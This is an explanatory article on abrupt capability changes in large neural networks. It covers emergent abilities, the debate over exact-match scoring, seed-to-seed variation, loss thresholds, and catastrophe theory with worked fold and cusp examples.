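# Sudden changes in the behaviour of large neural networks: phase transitions, bifurcations, catastrophes and emergence

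## What counts as a sudden change in a large neural network

Large neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, machine translation and image generators. Most of what they do improves gradually as developers enlarge them and train them longer, but some abilities appear abruptly. The usual example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), its overall prediction error followed a smooth curve, while scores in reasoning, arithmetic and translation rose abruptly once models passed tens of billions of adjustable numbers (GPT-3 has 175 billion). Researchers call such jumps emergent abilities, bifurcations, catastrophes or phase transitions. These terms come from different fields, and each implies something that measurements could contradict.

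### Training a network and running it

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers representing a text or a picture, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and outputs other numbers. The arithmetic depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that nobody sets by hand. In a language model, the input is a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next.

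Training sets the parameters. The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's predictions are on the training examples. For a language model it is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect prediction costs nothing and a confident mistake costs a great deal. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step a computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in every parameter, and moves all of them a little way downhill:

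$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the parameters together, $L$ is the loss, $t$ is the step number and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of examples, which makes the path noisy.

Chance also enters through the random number generator that fills in the initial parameters and shuffles the training examples. The seed is the number that fixes what the generator produces, and two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with different parameters. How much this matters depends on when the randomness acts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Frankle and colleagues (2020) restarted training from saved copies of a network, each time with different noise. Copies restarted early could end in different valleys of the loss,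 while copies restarted later tended to reach solutions connected by a straight line through parameter space with almost no rise in loss. A jump seen in a single run may therefore not appear in other runs of the same recipe.

After training the parameters normally stay fixed. A user supplies a prompt, which is the text that the network has to continue: a question, an instruction, or a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. The network then produces its answer one token at a time, and the sampling temperature controls how much chance enters each choice. The network first gives every token $a$ a score $z_a$. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, write the probability of choosing that token at temperature $T$ as

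$$p_a(T) = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ the best token has a probability of 67%. Halving the temperature raises this to 87%, and doubling it lowers it to 51%. In *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) estimated the temperature at which a given model best fits existing texts. Most collections were close to 1, with jokes at 1.1 and Python code at 0.9.

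### Control variables, state variables and five axes

Any claim about a jump involves at least two quantities, a control variable and a state variable. Somebody changes the control variable from outside, for example by varying the size of the model or the sampling temperature. The state variable describes what the system is doing and responds to the change. It could be a test score, the loss, or the strength of some internal component. For a pan of water on a stove, the stove setting is a control variable and the water's density is a state variable.

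Whether a change counts as sudden depends partly on the state variable chosen. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an ability by the sequence of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule together. To show why the scoring rule matters, Zhao gives the example of a hidden score that grows gently with scale $s$, as $z = a\log s + b$. If the test awards a point only when $z$ exceeds some threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 even though $z$ changes smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) objected that many emergent abilities may be products of the scoring rule in this way, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Any other explanation of a jump in a score is weak until this objection has been answered.

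Researchers have reported or proposed jumps along five axes.

The first is the size of the model, measured by its number of parameters or the computation used to train it. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, reproduces a plot by Wei and colleagues (2022) of scores in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA score near the level of guessing until training takes about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, and then their scores climb quickly.

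A jump can also happen during a single training run. Induction heads are components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In the models that Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied, these heads formed roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Barez and colleagues report that the models' use of earlier context improved sharply in the same window, while the total loss showed only a small bump. Grokking, a network's sudden success on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training examples, also happens during training.

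Behaviour can also change suddenly as the amount or mixture of training data varies. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes networks trained on a mixture of text in which only a set of biographies was dense in facts. Recall of those facts jumped as the biographies' share of the mixture rose, and at low shares longer training barely helped. With the share held fixed, accuracy rose sharply to more than 60% once the model passed a threshold size, and a larger share lowered that threshold. The jump therefore lies along a line in the plane of model size and biography share, and an experimenter can cross it by changing either one.

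Once a network is trained, a user can still change its prompt or context. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) offers a simple model, rather than a measurement, of how such a change could cause a jump. In this model, the network follows the rule that the prompt calls for only while that rule scores higher than the habit it learned in training, so a small addition to the prompt can flip the output when the two scores are nearly equal.

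The last axis is the sampling temperature. Low temperatures can produce repetitive text and high temperatures can produce incoherent text, with natural-looking text mostly in between. Some researchers have reported a genuine transition between these regimes in the output of small language models, but Kühn and Rosenow say the question is still debated.

These axes differ in what happens between two neighbouring measurements, and this limits what an experiment can show. Two points on a curve of model size are separate networks, each trained from scratch, so no state carries over that could lag behind or get stuck. Two points on a curve of training steps are the same network at two times. Time is an awkward control variable because it runs only forwards and the parameters are still changing as it advances. The prompt and the temperature are the only axes along which an experimenter can move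 in both directions with one trained network.

### Steep curves and discontinuous ones

A curve is discontinuous at a point if it approaches one value from the left and a different value from the right. A steep smooth curve passes through every value in between, even if it does so over a very narrow interval. The two can look identical on a printed graph, because the graph is usually drawn by connecting a few points.

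Consider a score that depends on $x$, the logarithm (to base 10) of the training computation, as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-x_c)/w}}$$

This curve is smooth for every positive width $w$. If the midpoint $x_c$ is 22.5 and $w$ is 0.1, the curve predicts a score of 0.7% for a model trained with $10^{22}$ operations and 99.3% for one trained with $10^{23}$, where a true step would give 0 and 100%. On a test with 200 questions, that is a difference of one or two answers at either end, well within the noise. Training more models in between would lower the largest width compatible with the data, but no finite number of models could bring it to zero, because any finite set of points, no two at the same value of $x$, can be fitted exactly by both a smooth polynomial and a staircase.

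Averaging can also make a sudden change look gradual. If training runs with different seeds jump at different steps, the average over many of them rises gently.

Theory alone can rule out a discontinuity at any positive temperature for texts of limited length. The formula for $p_a(T)$ is smooth in $T$ at every positive temperature. The probability of a whole text is a product of such factors, and there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so every average over those texts is also smooth in $T$. A discontinuity could appear only for infinitely long texts or in some other infinite limit. Similarly, McKenzie notes that the discontinuities of a phase transition in physics exist only in an infinite system. Zhao's definition of a candidate for emergence requires each finite curve to be smooth and the curves to approach a limit that changes sharply. Researchers can therefore test whether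 the change keeps getting narrower as the system grows. If it stops narrowing and stays smooth at every size, it is a crossover.

Another test needs only one system, provided that its control variable can go back. McKenzie illustrates it with a model of a crowd, taken from the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, in which every person answers yes ($+1$) or no ($-1$). The control variable is an incentive $F$ to answer yes, and the state variable is the average answer $m$. People also imitate one another with a strength $J$. For a large crowd of identical people, and with the noise in their decisions set to a convenient level, the average has to satisfy

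$$m = \tanh(F + Jm)$$

When $J$ is 0.9, raising the incentive $F$ from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ moves $m$ smoothly but steeply from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, about five times the change in $F$. Lowering $F$ again retraces the same curve. When $J$ is 1.5, the crowd stays mostly at no until $F$ reaches about $0.21$, and then $m$ jumps from $-0.58$ to $0.92$. If $F$ is then lowered, the crowd stays mostly at yes until $F$ falls to about $-0.21$, a lag called hysteresis. A coarse survey taken as incentives rise would show a sharp rise in both crowds, and only lowering the incentives again would reveal the difference.

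Repeated trials at a single setting also distinguish the two crowds. With no incentive, the crowd with $J=1.5$ settles near $-0.86$ or near $0.86$, depending on where it started, and almost never in between. The other crowd always settles near zero. Results that fall into two clusters like this are called bimodal. A steep slope alone does not produce them when every trial uses exactly the same setting.

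### Four names for a jump

Much of the literature on neural networks uses the names loosely. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) "phase transition" covers any abrupt change in a behaviour or metric, and Barez and colleagues apply it to qualitative shifts without assuming that they are discontinuous. That is convenient for a survey, but it leaves nothing to test beyond the abruptness itself. Taken strictly, the four names make these claims:

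- To call an ability emergent, in the sense of Wei and colleagues, is to claim that smaller models lack it and larger models have it.
- To call a jump a bifurcation is to claim that the number or the stability of a dynamical system's rest states or cycles changes as a control variable passes a critical value.
- To call it a catastrophe is to claim that the system was resting in a minimum of a smooth function of its state, the potential, and that it moved to a distant state when that minimum disappeared.
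- To call it a phase transition is to claim that the collective behaviour of the system changes in a singular way, exactly so only in the limit of infinite size.

The mathematical term "catastrophe" does not imply harm. A network that suddenly goes from guessing to near-perfect answers may have gone through a catastrophe in this sense. Harmful changes in behaviour may also develop without one.

Emergence is the weakest of the four claims because it doesn't specify the shape of the curve or the mechanism. McKenzie defines emergence more broadly, as a property of the whole that the parts lack, and uses examples from physics to show that novelty and discontinuity don't always occur together. Glasses acquire new properties through a smooth crossover. Boiling is discontinuous, but a liquid can also become a gas without a jump if its pressure and temperature follow a suitable path.

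The claims can also overlap. In the crowd with $J=1.5$, the jump at $F=0.21$ is a catastrophe, and it is also a bifurcation because a rest state vanishes there. The same crowd has a phase transition at $F=0$. Given unlimited time, the crowd would always end on the side the incentive favours, so it would switch as soon as $F$ changed sign. In practice it stays stuck, because the time it takes to switch grows exponentially with the number of people. Both descriptions are correct, but they place the jump at different values of $F$, and which value an observer finds depends on how long they wait.

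The crowd is also an easy case because each person responds only to the average answer, so that one number describes everybody. The parameters of a neural network have no such arrangement built in, and for most of the jumps above the researchers did not know the right state variable in advance. That leaves the questions of which of the four descriptions fits which jump, and when one or two variables and a smooth potential can describe a system with millions or billions of parameters.

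## Emergence with scale: jumps in scores, jumps in models and differences between training runs

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

One of their examples is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. The test covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models got almost nothing right across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the version with 13 billion parameters ($2\times10^{22}$ operations) did sharply better. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at 68 billion parameters and $10^{23}$ operations.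 The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task. Wei and colleagues accept this, and add that better training data may allow smaller models to gain an ability.

Results on another test, Word in Context, explain some of the interest in the idea. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance on this test of word meaning, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google then trained PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about five times as much computation, and it beat chance without the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested. So a flat curve is weak evidence that a method has reached its limit. According to the 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the appendix of the 2022 paper lists 137 emergent abilities.

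Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that scoring could make gradual improvement look sudden. If a test gives credit only when a long answer matches the correct one exactly, small improvements could compound without visibly raising the score until it jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even at model sizes where the score was still near chance. But they thought this explanation incomplete, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

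### What exact-match scoring does to smooth progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generalised this doubt in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the scoring rule produces the jump. They regraded addition problems with new metrics and, according to Quanta Magazine, found that larger models got steadily more of the digit sequence right.

If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability $s$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $s^{10}$.

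| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of fully correct answers to 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 181 |

A model that gets half its tokens right has an 82% chance of scoring exactly zero on this test. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the expected score from 0.1% to 0.6%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the score from 11% to 35%. These figures are only a guide, because real errors are rarely independent, but the same gain in $s$ clearly adds more to the score when $s$ is already high.

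Strictly speaking, $s^{10}$ contains no jump. It is a smooth curve that starts almost flat and has a slope of 10 by the time $s$ reaches 1. A true step needs a pass-or-fail threshold, like the one in Zhao's example of the hidden score. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, proved a theorem about this case. Let $s(n)$ be the quantity of interest in the $n$-th model of a series, and suppose that it never falls and tends to 1. Let the score $m(n)$ be 1 if $s(n)$ has reached a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. Then

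$$s(N-1) < \tau \le s(N) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(N-1)=0,\;\; m(N)=1$$

and this can happen even if no single step $s(n)-s(n-1)$ is larger than $\epsilon$, however small $\epsilon$ is. The proof is short: choose a sequence that climbs from 0 towards 1 in steps smaller than $\epsilon$, and it has to cross $\tau$ somewhere. So nobody can infer a jump in a model from a jump in a pass-or-fail score. The theorem gives no reason to think that any particular ability did grow smoothly.

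Alpay and Alakkad add that a uniformly continuous score can't turn sufficiently small steps in the underlying quantity into large steps in the score. A jump in such a score therefore shows that the underlying quantity moved by at least some definite amount, though that amount may be modest. Exact match over ten tokens is itself continuous in $s$, with a slope of at most 10, so a jump of 0.5 in the score guarantees only that $s$ moved by at least 0.05.

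They also estimate how much exact matching delays an apparent threshold. Suppose an answer has $k$ parts, and the error rate on each part is at most $a\lambda^{-\alpha}$ at scale $\lambda$. A single part has then reached a success rate of $\tau$ by the scale $(a/(1-\tau))^{1/\alpha}$, and all $k$ parts together have reached it by

$$\lambda = \left(\frac{ka}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

which is later by a factor of $k^{1/\alpha}$. Alpay and Alakkad word this as the scale at which exact match first clears the threshold, but their proof only shows that it has cleared it by then. With ten parts, a threshold of one half and errors that fall as the square root of scale, the formula gives a delay of 100 times. If the error rate equals its bound, solving for the crossing directly gives about 56 times. Either way, a change of grading rule could move an apparent threshold by more than an order of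 magnitude.

They then tested a panel of current language models. On a task with several parts, exact match stayed near zero for all but one model, while the partial-credit score rose smoothly. A jump in one model is weak evidence about scale, particularly because the models on such a panel can differ in many ways besides size.

Averaging over questions can also be misleading, as Zhao points out in the monograph on deep learning theory. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Across four increasing model sizes, accuracy is 60%, 50%, 40% and 40% on the easy half, and 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% on the hard half. The average stays at 30% for the first three sizes and then jumps to 45%, although accuracy on the hard half improved from the start.

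### A threshold that survives continuous scores

The choice of metric doesn't account for every reported case. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites Schaeffer's own paper, in which 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with strong breakthroughs stayed emergent.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made a more direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They replaced model size on the horizontal axis with pre-training loss, the average loss on the general text that a model learns from, because size alone is a poor guide to what a model has learned. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from school and professional exams, because it was trained on more text and better-filtered text.

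In "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024), Du et al. trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell largely on one curve for each dataset. On eight datasets, scores improved from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. On these, all models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb.

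To test the metric explanation, Du and colleagues regraded MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The average probability that a model gave to the correct option stayed at chance until about the same loss and then rose. The other measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij}-\hat y_{ij}\right)^2$$

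Here $\hat y_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. A model that gives every option a probability of 25% scores 0.75 regardless of the questions, and before the threshold the models did no better than that. Their Brier scores did improve before the threshold, but a model can lower its score towards 0.75 merely by becoming less confident in wrong answers, so the improvement need not be the hidden progress that Schaeffer predicts.

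Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Write $L$ for the loss, $\eta$ for the threshold, and set the performance of guessing to zero. Performance is then 0 while $L \ge \eta$, and some function $f(L)$ that rises as the loss falls below $\eta$. For models trained on a fixed number of tokens, loss follows $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$ in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $L_\infty$, $N_0$ and $\alpha$. The ability therefore appears at

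$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

This recovers a threshold in model size from a threshold in loss.

Past the threshold the scores climb gradually, so the curve has a corner rather than a step. This contradicts the idea that a continuous score will always show steady progress from the smallest models upwards, but it doesn't show that any score jumps. The check with continuous scores covers only two multiple-choice tests. The threshold loss of 2.2 isn't universal, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model cuts text into tokens.

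### Hundreds of runs at each size

Most published scaling curves plot a single training run at each size, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that this caused the jumps. Summers and Dinneen had already found in 2021 that changing one initial weight by about $10^{-10}$ can have the same effect as redrawing all the weights (recounted in Havlík, 2025, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*).

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on two tasks. In the addition task, the networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote the digits of the sum in reverse order, and hints marked each digit's position. In the counting task, the networks listed the numbers from one value to another. They trained on lists of up to 30 numbers and were tested on lists of 60. For each network size, the researchers trained 200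 networks on addition and 250 on counting, varying only the random seed.

They first drew conventional scaling curves, with one seed per curve, and compared them using two measures from BIG-Bench. Both measures divide the total rise in the score by a typical step between neighbouring sizes. Linearity uses the root mean square of the steps. Breakthroughness uses the square root of the median squared step, which one big jump hardly affects. The scores 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give 4 on both measures, while 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 1 give about 2 for linearity and 100 for breakthroughness.

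On the counting task, seed 93 gave a curve with a dramatic breakthrough across model sizes, while seed 205 gave a nearly straight one. A researcher who had used only one of these seeds would have reported emergence with the first and no emergence with the second. The same seed produces unrelated initial weights at different sizes, so sharing a seed doesn't link the networks along a curve.

The spread of scores at each size explained why some curves jumped and others looked smooth. On addition, at many sizes, the runs fell into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group. A curve jumps when the run at one size comes from the low group and the run at the next size comes from the high group. If consecutive runs come from the same group, and that group's accuracy changes gradually with size, the curve looks smooth.

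A gradual rise in the share of successful runs can make the most common score jump. Suppose that failed runs score 5%, successful runs score 90%, and the share of successful runs rises from 45% at one model size to 55% at the next. The average score rises from 43% to 52%, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern on addition. The most common result jumped at a certain width or depth, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually.

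There was one exception to this gradual pattern. No addition network succeeded at the smallest sizes, and then a group of highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or a width of two attention heads (the parallel units in each layer that take in information from earlier tokens). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. The counting task also has a minimum, because one-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer lists at every width. Since layers come in whole numbers, varying depth can't establish whether the change from two layers to three is a steep curve or a step. But the threshold for addition is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

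The success rate can also fall as networks grow. On the counting task, average accuracy dropped over a range of widths and then recovered. The dip occurred entirely because fewer networks scored above 50%. The accuracy of those that did kept rising throughout.

### Do the two groups depend on the scoring rule?

These results all used exact match, so Schaeffer's objection also applies here. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token in the answer, averaged over the test questions. For a fixed set of tokens, this quantity varies continuously with the individual losses. The addition runs still formed two groups. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out.

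Even a smooth score can split one broad spread of runs into two clusters if it flattens out near 0 and 1. Loss is a better check on whether the clusters are real, because it has no upper limit where failed runs could pile up.

The researchers couldn't afford to train hundreds of large models from scratch, so they started instead from the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training the whole network on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

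With 5% of the mixture from MMLU, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. With 10%, the runs split: one group stayed near zero and the other reached at least 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around that level or higher. The larger model already did so consistently at 10%, and it split into two groups at lower proportions. (An appendix gives 20 runs per mixture, where the main text gives 80, for the comparison of mixtures on the larger model.)

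The split at 10% persisted when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on MMLU. They applied Hartigan's dip test, which finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between the two. If the true distribution had one peak, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments ($p<0.001$). The low-scoring models also fell into groups that were visible in the loss but not in accuracy. The models' training losses had a single smooth peak, so the grouping was specific to MMLU and didn't come from some runs having trained better overall.

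The failing models scored near zero, which is worse than guessing on a four-option test, because they didn't produce valid answers. The two groups of models therefore differ mostly in whether they had relearned the multiple-choice format. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the format drives sudden improvements on MMLU generally. The results of Du and colleagues count somewhat against this, since their models improved from the start on a reading-comprehension test with a similar format. Du and colleagues suspected that MMLU's threshold came from its difficulty.

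In a further experiment, on English grammar, the two groups had learned different rules. Small transformers had to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network that moves the main auxiliary verb produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces an ungrammatical sentence. The question examples in training fitted both rules. The researchers varied how many of the other training sentences had the nested structure that favours the correct rule, and trained 80 networks per setting.

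When 10% of those sentences were nested, some networks scored 0 on the test and others 80 to 100%. Even when all of them were nested, some networks still learned the wrong rule. The results also depended on network size. With 90% nested sentences, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and a few scored 0. The average over all seeds also rose sharply, from near zero to about 80% at the 10% mixture. So averages over many runs don't always change gradually, and on this task the probability of success seems to have changed quickly.

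### What this changes in the dispute

On these tasks, a continuous measure did not turn the apparent breakthroughs into steady progress, contrary to what Schaeffer's argument implies, and two networks that differed only in their seeds could end up far apart even in loss. But the results also undermine the habit of treating the size at which a curve jumps as the size that the ability requires. A smaller network may be able to learn the task but usually fail to, in which case the published threshold marks the size at which success became likely. Consistent with this, Snell and colleagues found in a 2024 study, which Zhao and colleagues cite, that fine-tuning (extra training on a particular task) can make an ability appear at smaller sizes.

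Havlík objects that the debate over metrics and loss thresholds misses what emergence is. He defines it as the appearance of capabilities in a complex system that cannot be reduced to the behaviour of its parts. He may be right about the word's meaning, but a capability could be irreducible in this sense and still grow gradually, so his argument doesn't bear on whether the curves jump.

It is uncertain how far the new results extend to large models. Zhao and colleagues trained each addition or counting network on one graphics processor within six hours. The Qwen2.5 runs used larger models, but every run inherited almost all of its weights from the same original, which could make the runs more alike than independently trained models. The researchers had also erased the output layer and then supplied too little data to restore the original performance, which could produce failures that ordinary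 training would avoid. The experiments establish that differences between seeds can produce emergent-looking curves, but not how many of the 137 abilities on the 2022 list arose in this way.

### Predicting a jump in advance

If exact matching hides progress, more sensitive measurements of small models should reveal improvements that will later show up in the scores of larger ones. A model with a success rate of 0.001 will usually get none of 200 questions right, but 10,000 attempts would yield about ten successes. Du and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Hu and colleagues to predict emergent abilities with a metric of "infinite resolution". The crossing formula of Alpay and Alakkad could also be used for forecasting if the error rate on single parts of an answer has been measured and keeps falling at the same pace.

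A different kind of forecast uses a loss threshold, $\eta$. Once $\eta$ is known for a task, the scaling law for loss gives the model size that should reach it. But Du and colleagues learned the value 2.2 from models that had already crossed it, and they warn that there may be no new thresholds at larger scales. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models, which doesn't require a model that has already crossed the threshold, but this measures what a model can learn from extra examples rather than what it will do without them.

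If outcomes vary by seed, a forecaster has to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. One small run is nearly useless for this, because if 10% of runs succeed, it will miss the ability nine times out of ten. Even with 20 runs, there is a 12% chance that all of them miss it. Training many small networks would at least show whether a successful group exists. Zhao and colleagues track how the success rate changed on their own tasks but offer no formula for extending it to larger models.

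A rapid rise over calendar time is even weaker evidence. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The control variable in this comparison is the date, and the two scores belong to models from different companies. The models may differ in size, training data, training method and the computation they spend on each answer, so the rise can't show that a small change in size produced a large change in score. The software around the model also makes a large difference. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

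## Catastrophes: jumps of a system that minimises a smooth potential

On the addition task of Zhao and colleagues, networks of the same size tended either to fail or to do well, with few results in between. A system with two stable equilibria would produce the same pattern. Catastrophe theory describes mathematically how such equilibria merge and vanish as outside conditions change. The French mathematician René Thom set it out in a 1972 book. Christopher Zeeman of the University of Warwick named the theory and did much to publicise it, as Rosser recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (2003).

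A jump counts as a catastrophe only if the system was resting in a minimum of a potential. Whether a neural network meets this condition depends on which control variable the experimenter changes.

### What Thom classified

Catastrophe theory covers systems that always move downhill on a smooth potential $V$ and stop where it is flat:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\partial V(x;c)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the state and $c$ are the control variables, which determine the shape of the potential $V$. A minimum of $V$ is a stable rest state, because the system returns to it after a small push. A maximum is also a rest state, but the slightest push sends the system away from it.

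Zeeman's *Catastrophe Theory* (1976) describes a toy that works this way. A cardboard disc turns on a pin through its centre, and two rubber bands pull on a point near its rim. The far end of one band is fixed to a board, and the experimenter moves the far end of the other by hand. The disc turns until the elastic energy of the bands, which is the potential, reaches a minimum. The state variable is the angle of the disc, and the two control variables are the coordinates of the hand-held end. Most movements of the hand turn the disc smoothly, but the disc suddenly swings to the other side when the hand crosses a corner of a diamond-shaped region on the board, entering by one edge and leaving by the other.

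Thom's theorem covers generic potentials with up to four control variables. A potential is generic if small changes to it leave the pattern of rest states qualitatively unchanged. Near any point where rest states merge, a smooth change of coordinates turns the potential into one of seven standard polynomials. The system may have any number of state variables, because only one or two combinations of them matter near the merger. This reduction relies on the splitting lemma.

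Of the seven types, the fold, cusp, swallowtail and butterfly have one state variable, and one, two, three and four control variables respectively. The other three types have two state variables. The hyperbolic and elliptic umbilics have three control variables each, and the parabolic umbilic has four. Rosser gives eleven types for up to five control variables and infinitely many beyond that. With two control variables, only folds and cusps are possible.

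The theorem applies only near the merger, so it doesn't determine where the state ends up after a long jump. It also assumes that a potential exists. A system that settles into a repeating cycle, for example, isn't moving downhill on any potential. Zeeman acknowledged this problem for the brain, whose electrical rhythms are cycles, and wrote that the rules for jumps between cycles were not yet known.

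### The fold

The fold has one control variable, $a$:

$$V(x) = \frac{x^3}{3} - a x$$

The slope of this potential is $x^2 - a$. When $a$ is positive, there is a minimum at $x=\sqrt a$ and a maximum at $x=-\sqrt a$. As $a$ falls, they approach each other, and at $a=0$ they merge. When $a$ is negative, the slope is positive everywhere, so the system has no equilibrium.

The barrier that holds the state in its minimum has height $\tfrac43 a^{3/2}$, so reducing $a$ from 1 to 0.01 makes the barrier a thousand times lower. Any noise is therefore likely to push the state over the barrier slightly before the minimum disappears.

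In this polynomial the escaping state slides towards minus infinity. In a real system something stops it, such as another minimum farther away. The fold formula doesn't describe that minimum, so it can't predict the size of the jump on its own.

### The cusp, worked through

The cusp adds a second control variable, $b$, and with it a second minimum:

$$V(x) = \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{b x^2}{2} - a x$$

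The rest states are the solutions of

$$x^3 - b x - a = 0$$

and a rest state is a minimum if the curvature $3x^2 - b$ is positive there. A minimum disappears when its curvature reaches zero, at $x^2 = b/3$. Substituting $b = 3x^2$ into the equation for the rest states gives $a = -2x^3$, and therefore

$$27a^2 = 4b^3$$

In the $(a, b)$ plane, this equation gives two curves, called fold lines, which meet in a sharp point at $a=b=0$. The potential has two minima separated by a maximum when $(a, b)$ lies between the fold lines, and a single minimum when it lies outside them. Authors scale the polynomial differently. For example, the American Mathematical Society's *The Catastrophe Machine* (2000) uses $x^4 + bx^2 + ax$, with the sign of $b$ reversed, and obtains fold lines of the same shape.

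When $b=3$, the fold lines are at $a=-2$ and $a=2$. The system starts at $a=-3$, where the only rest state is $x=-2.10$, and $a$ rises slowly. At $a=-2$ a second minimum appears at $x=1$, but the state stays in the first. At $a=0$ the two minima are equally deep. By $a=1$ the new minimum is much deeper, with a potential of $-4.06$ against $-0.61$, but a barrier of height 0.78 still keeps the state in the first.

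At $a=2$ the equation for the rest states becomes $(x+1)^2(x-2)=0$. The old minimum has merged with the maximum at $x=-1$, and the only minimum left is at $x=2$, so the state jumps from $-1$ to $2$. If $a$ then falls, the state stays in the upper minimum until $a=-2$. There the equation becomes $(x-1)^2(x+2)=0$, and the state drops from $1$ to $-2$.

| $a$ (with $b=3$) | State while $a$ rises | State while $a$ falls | Deepest minimum |
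|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 | −1.88 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 | tie |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

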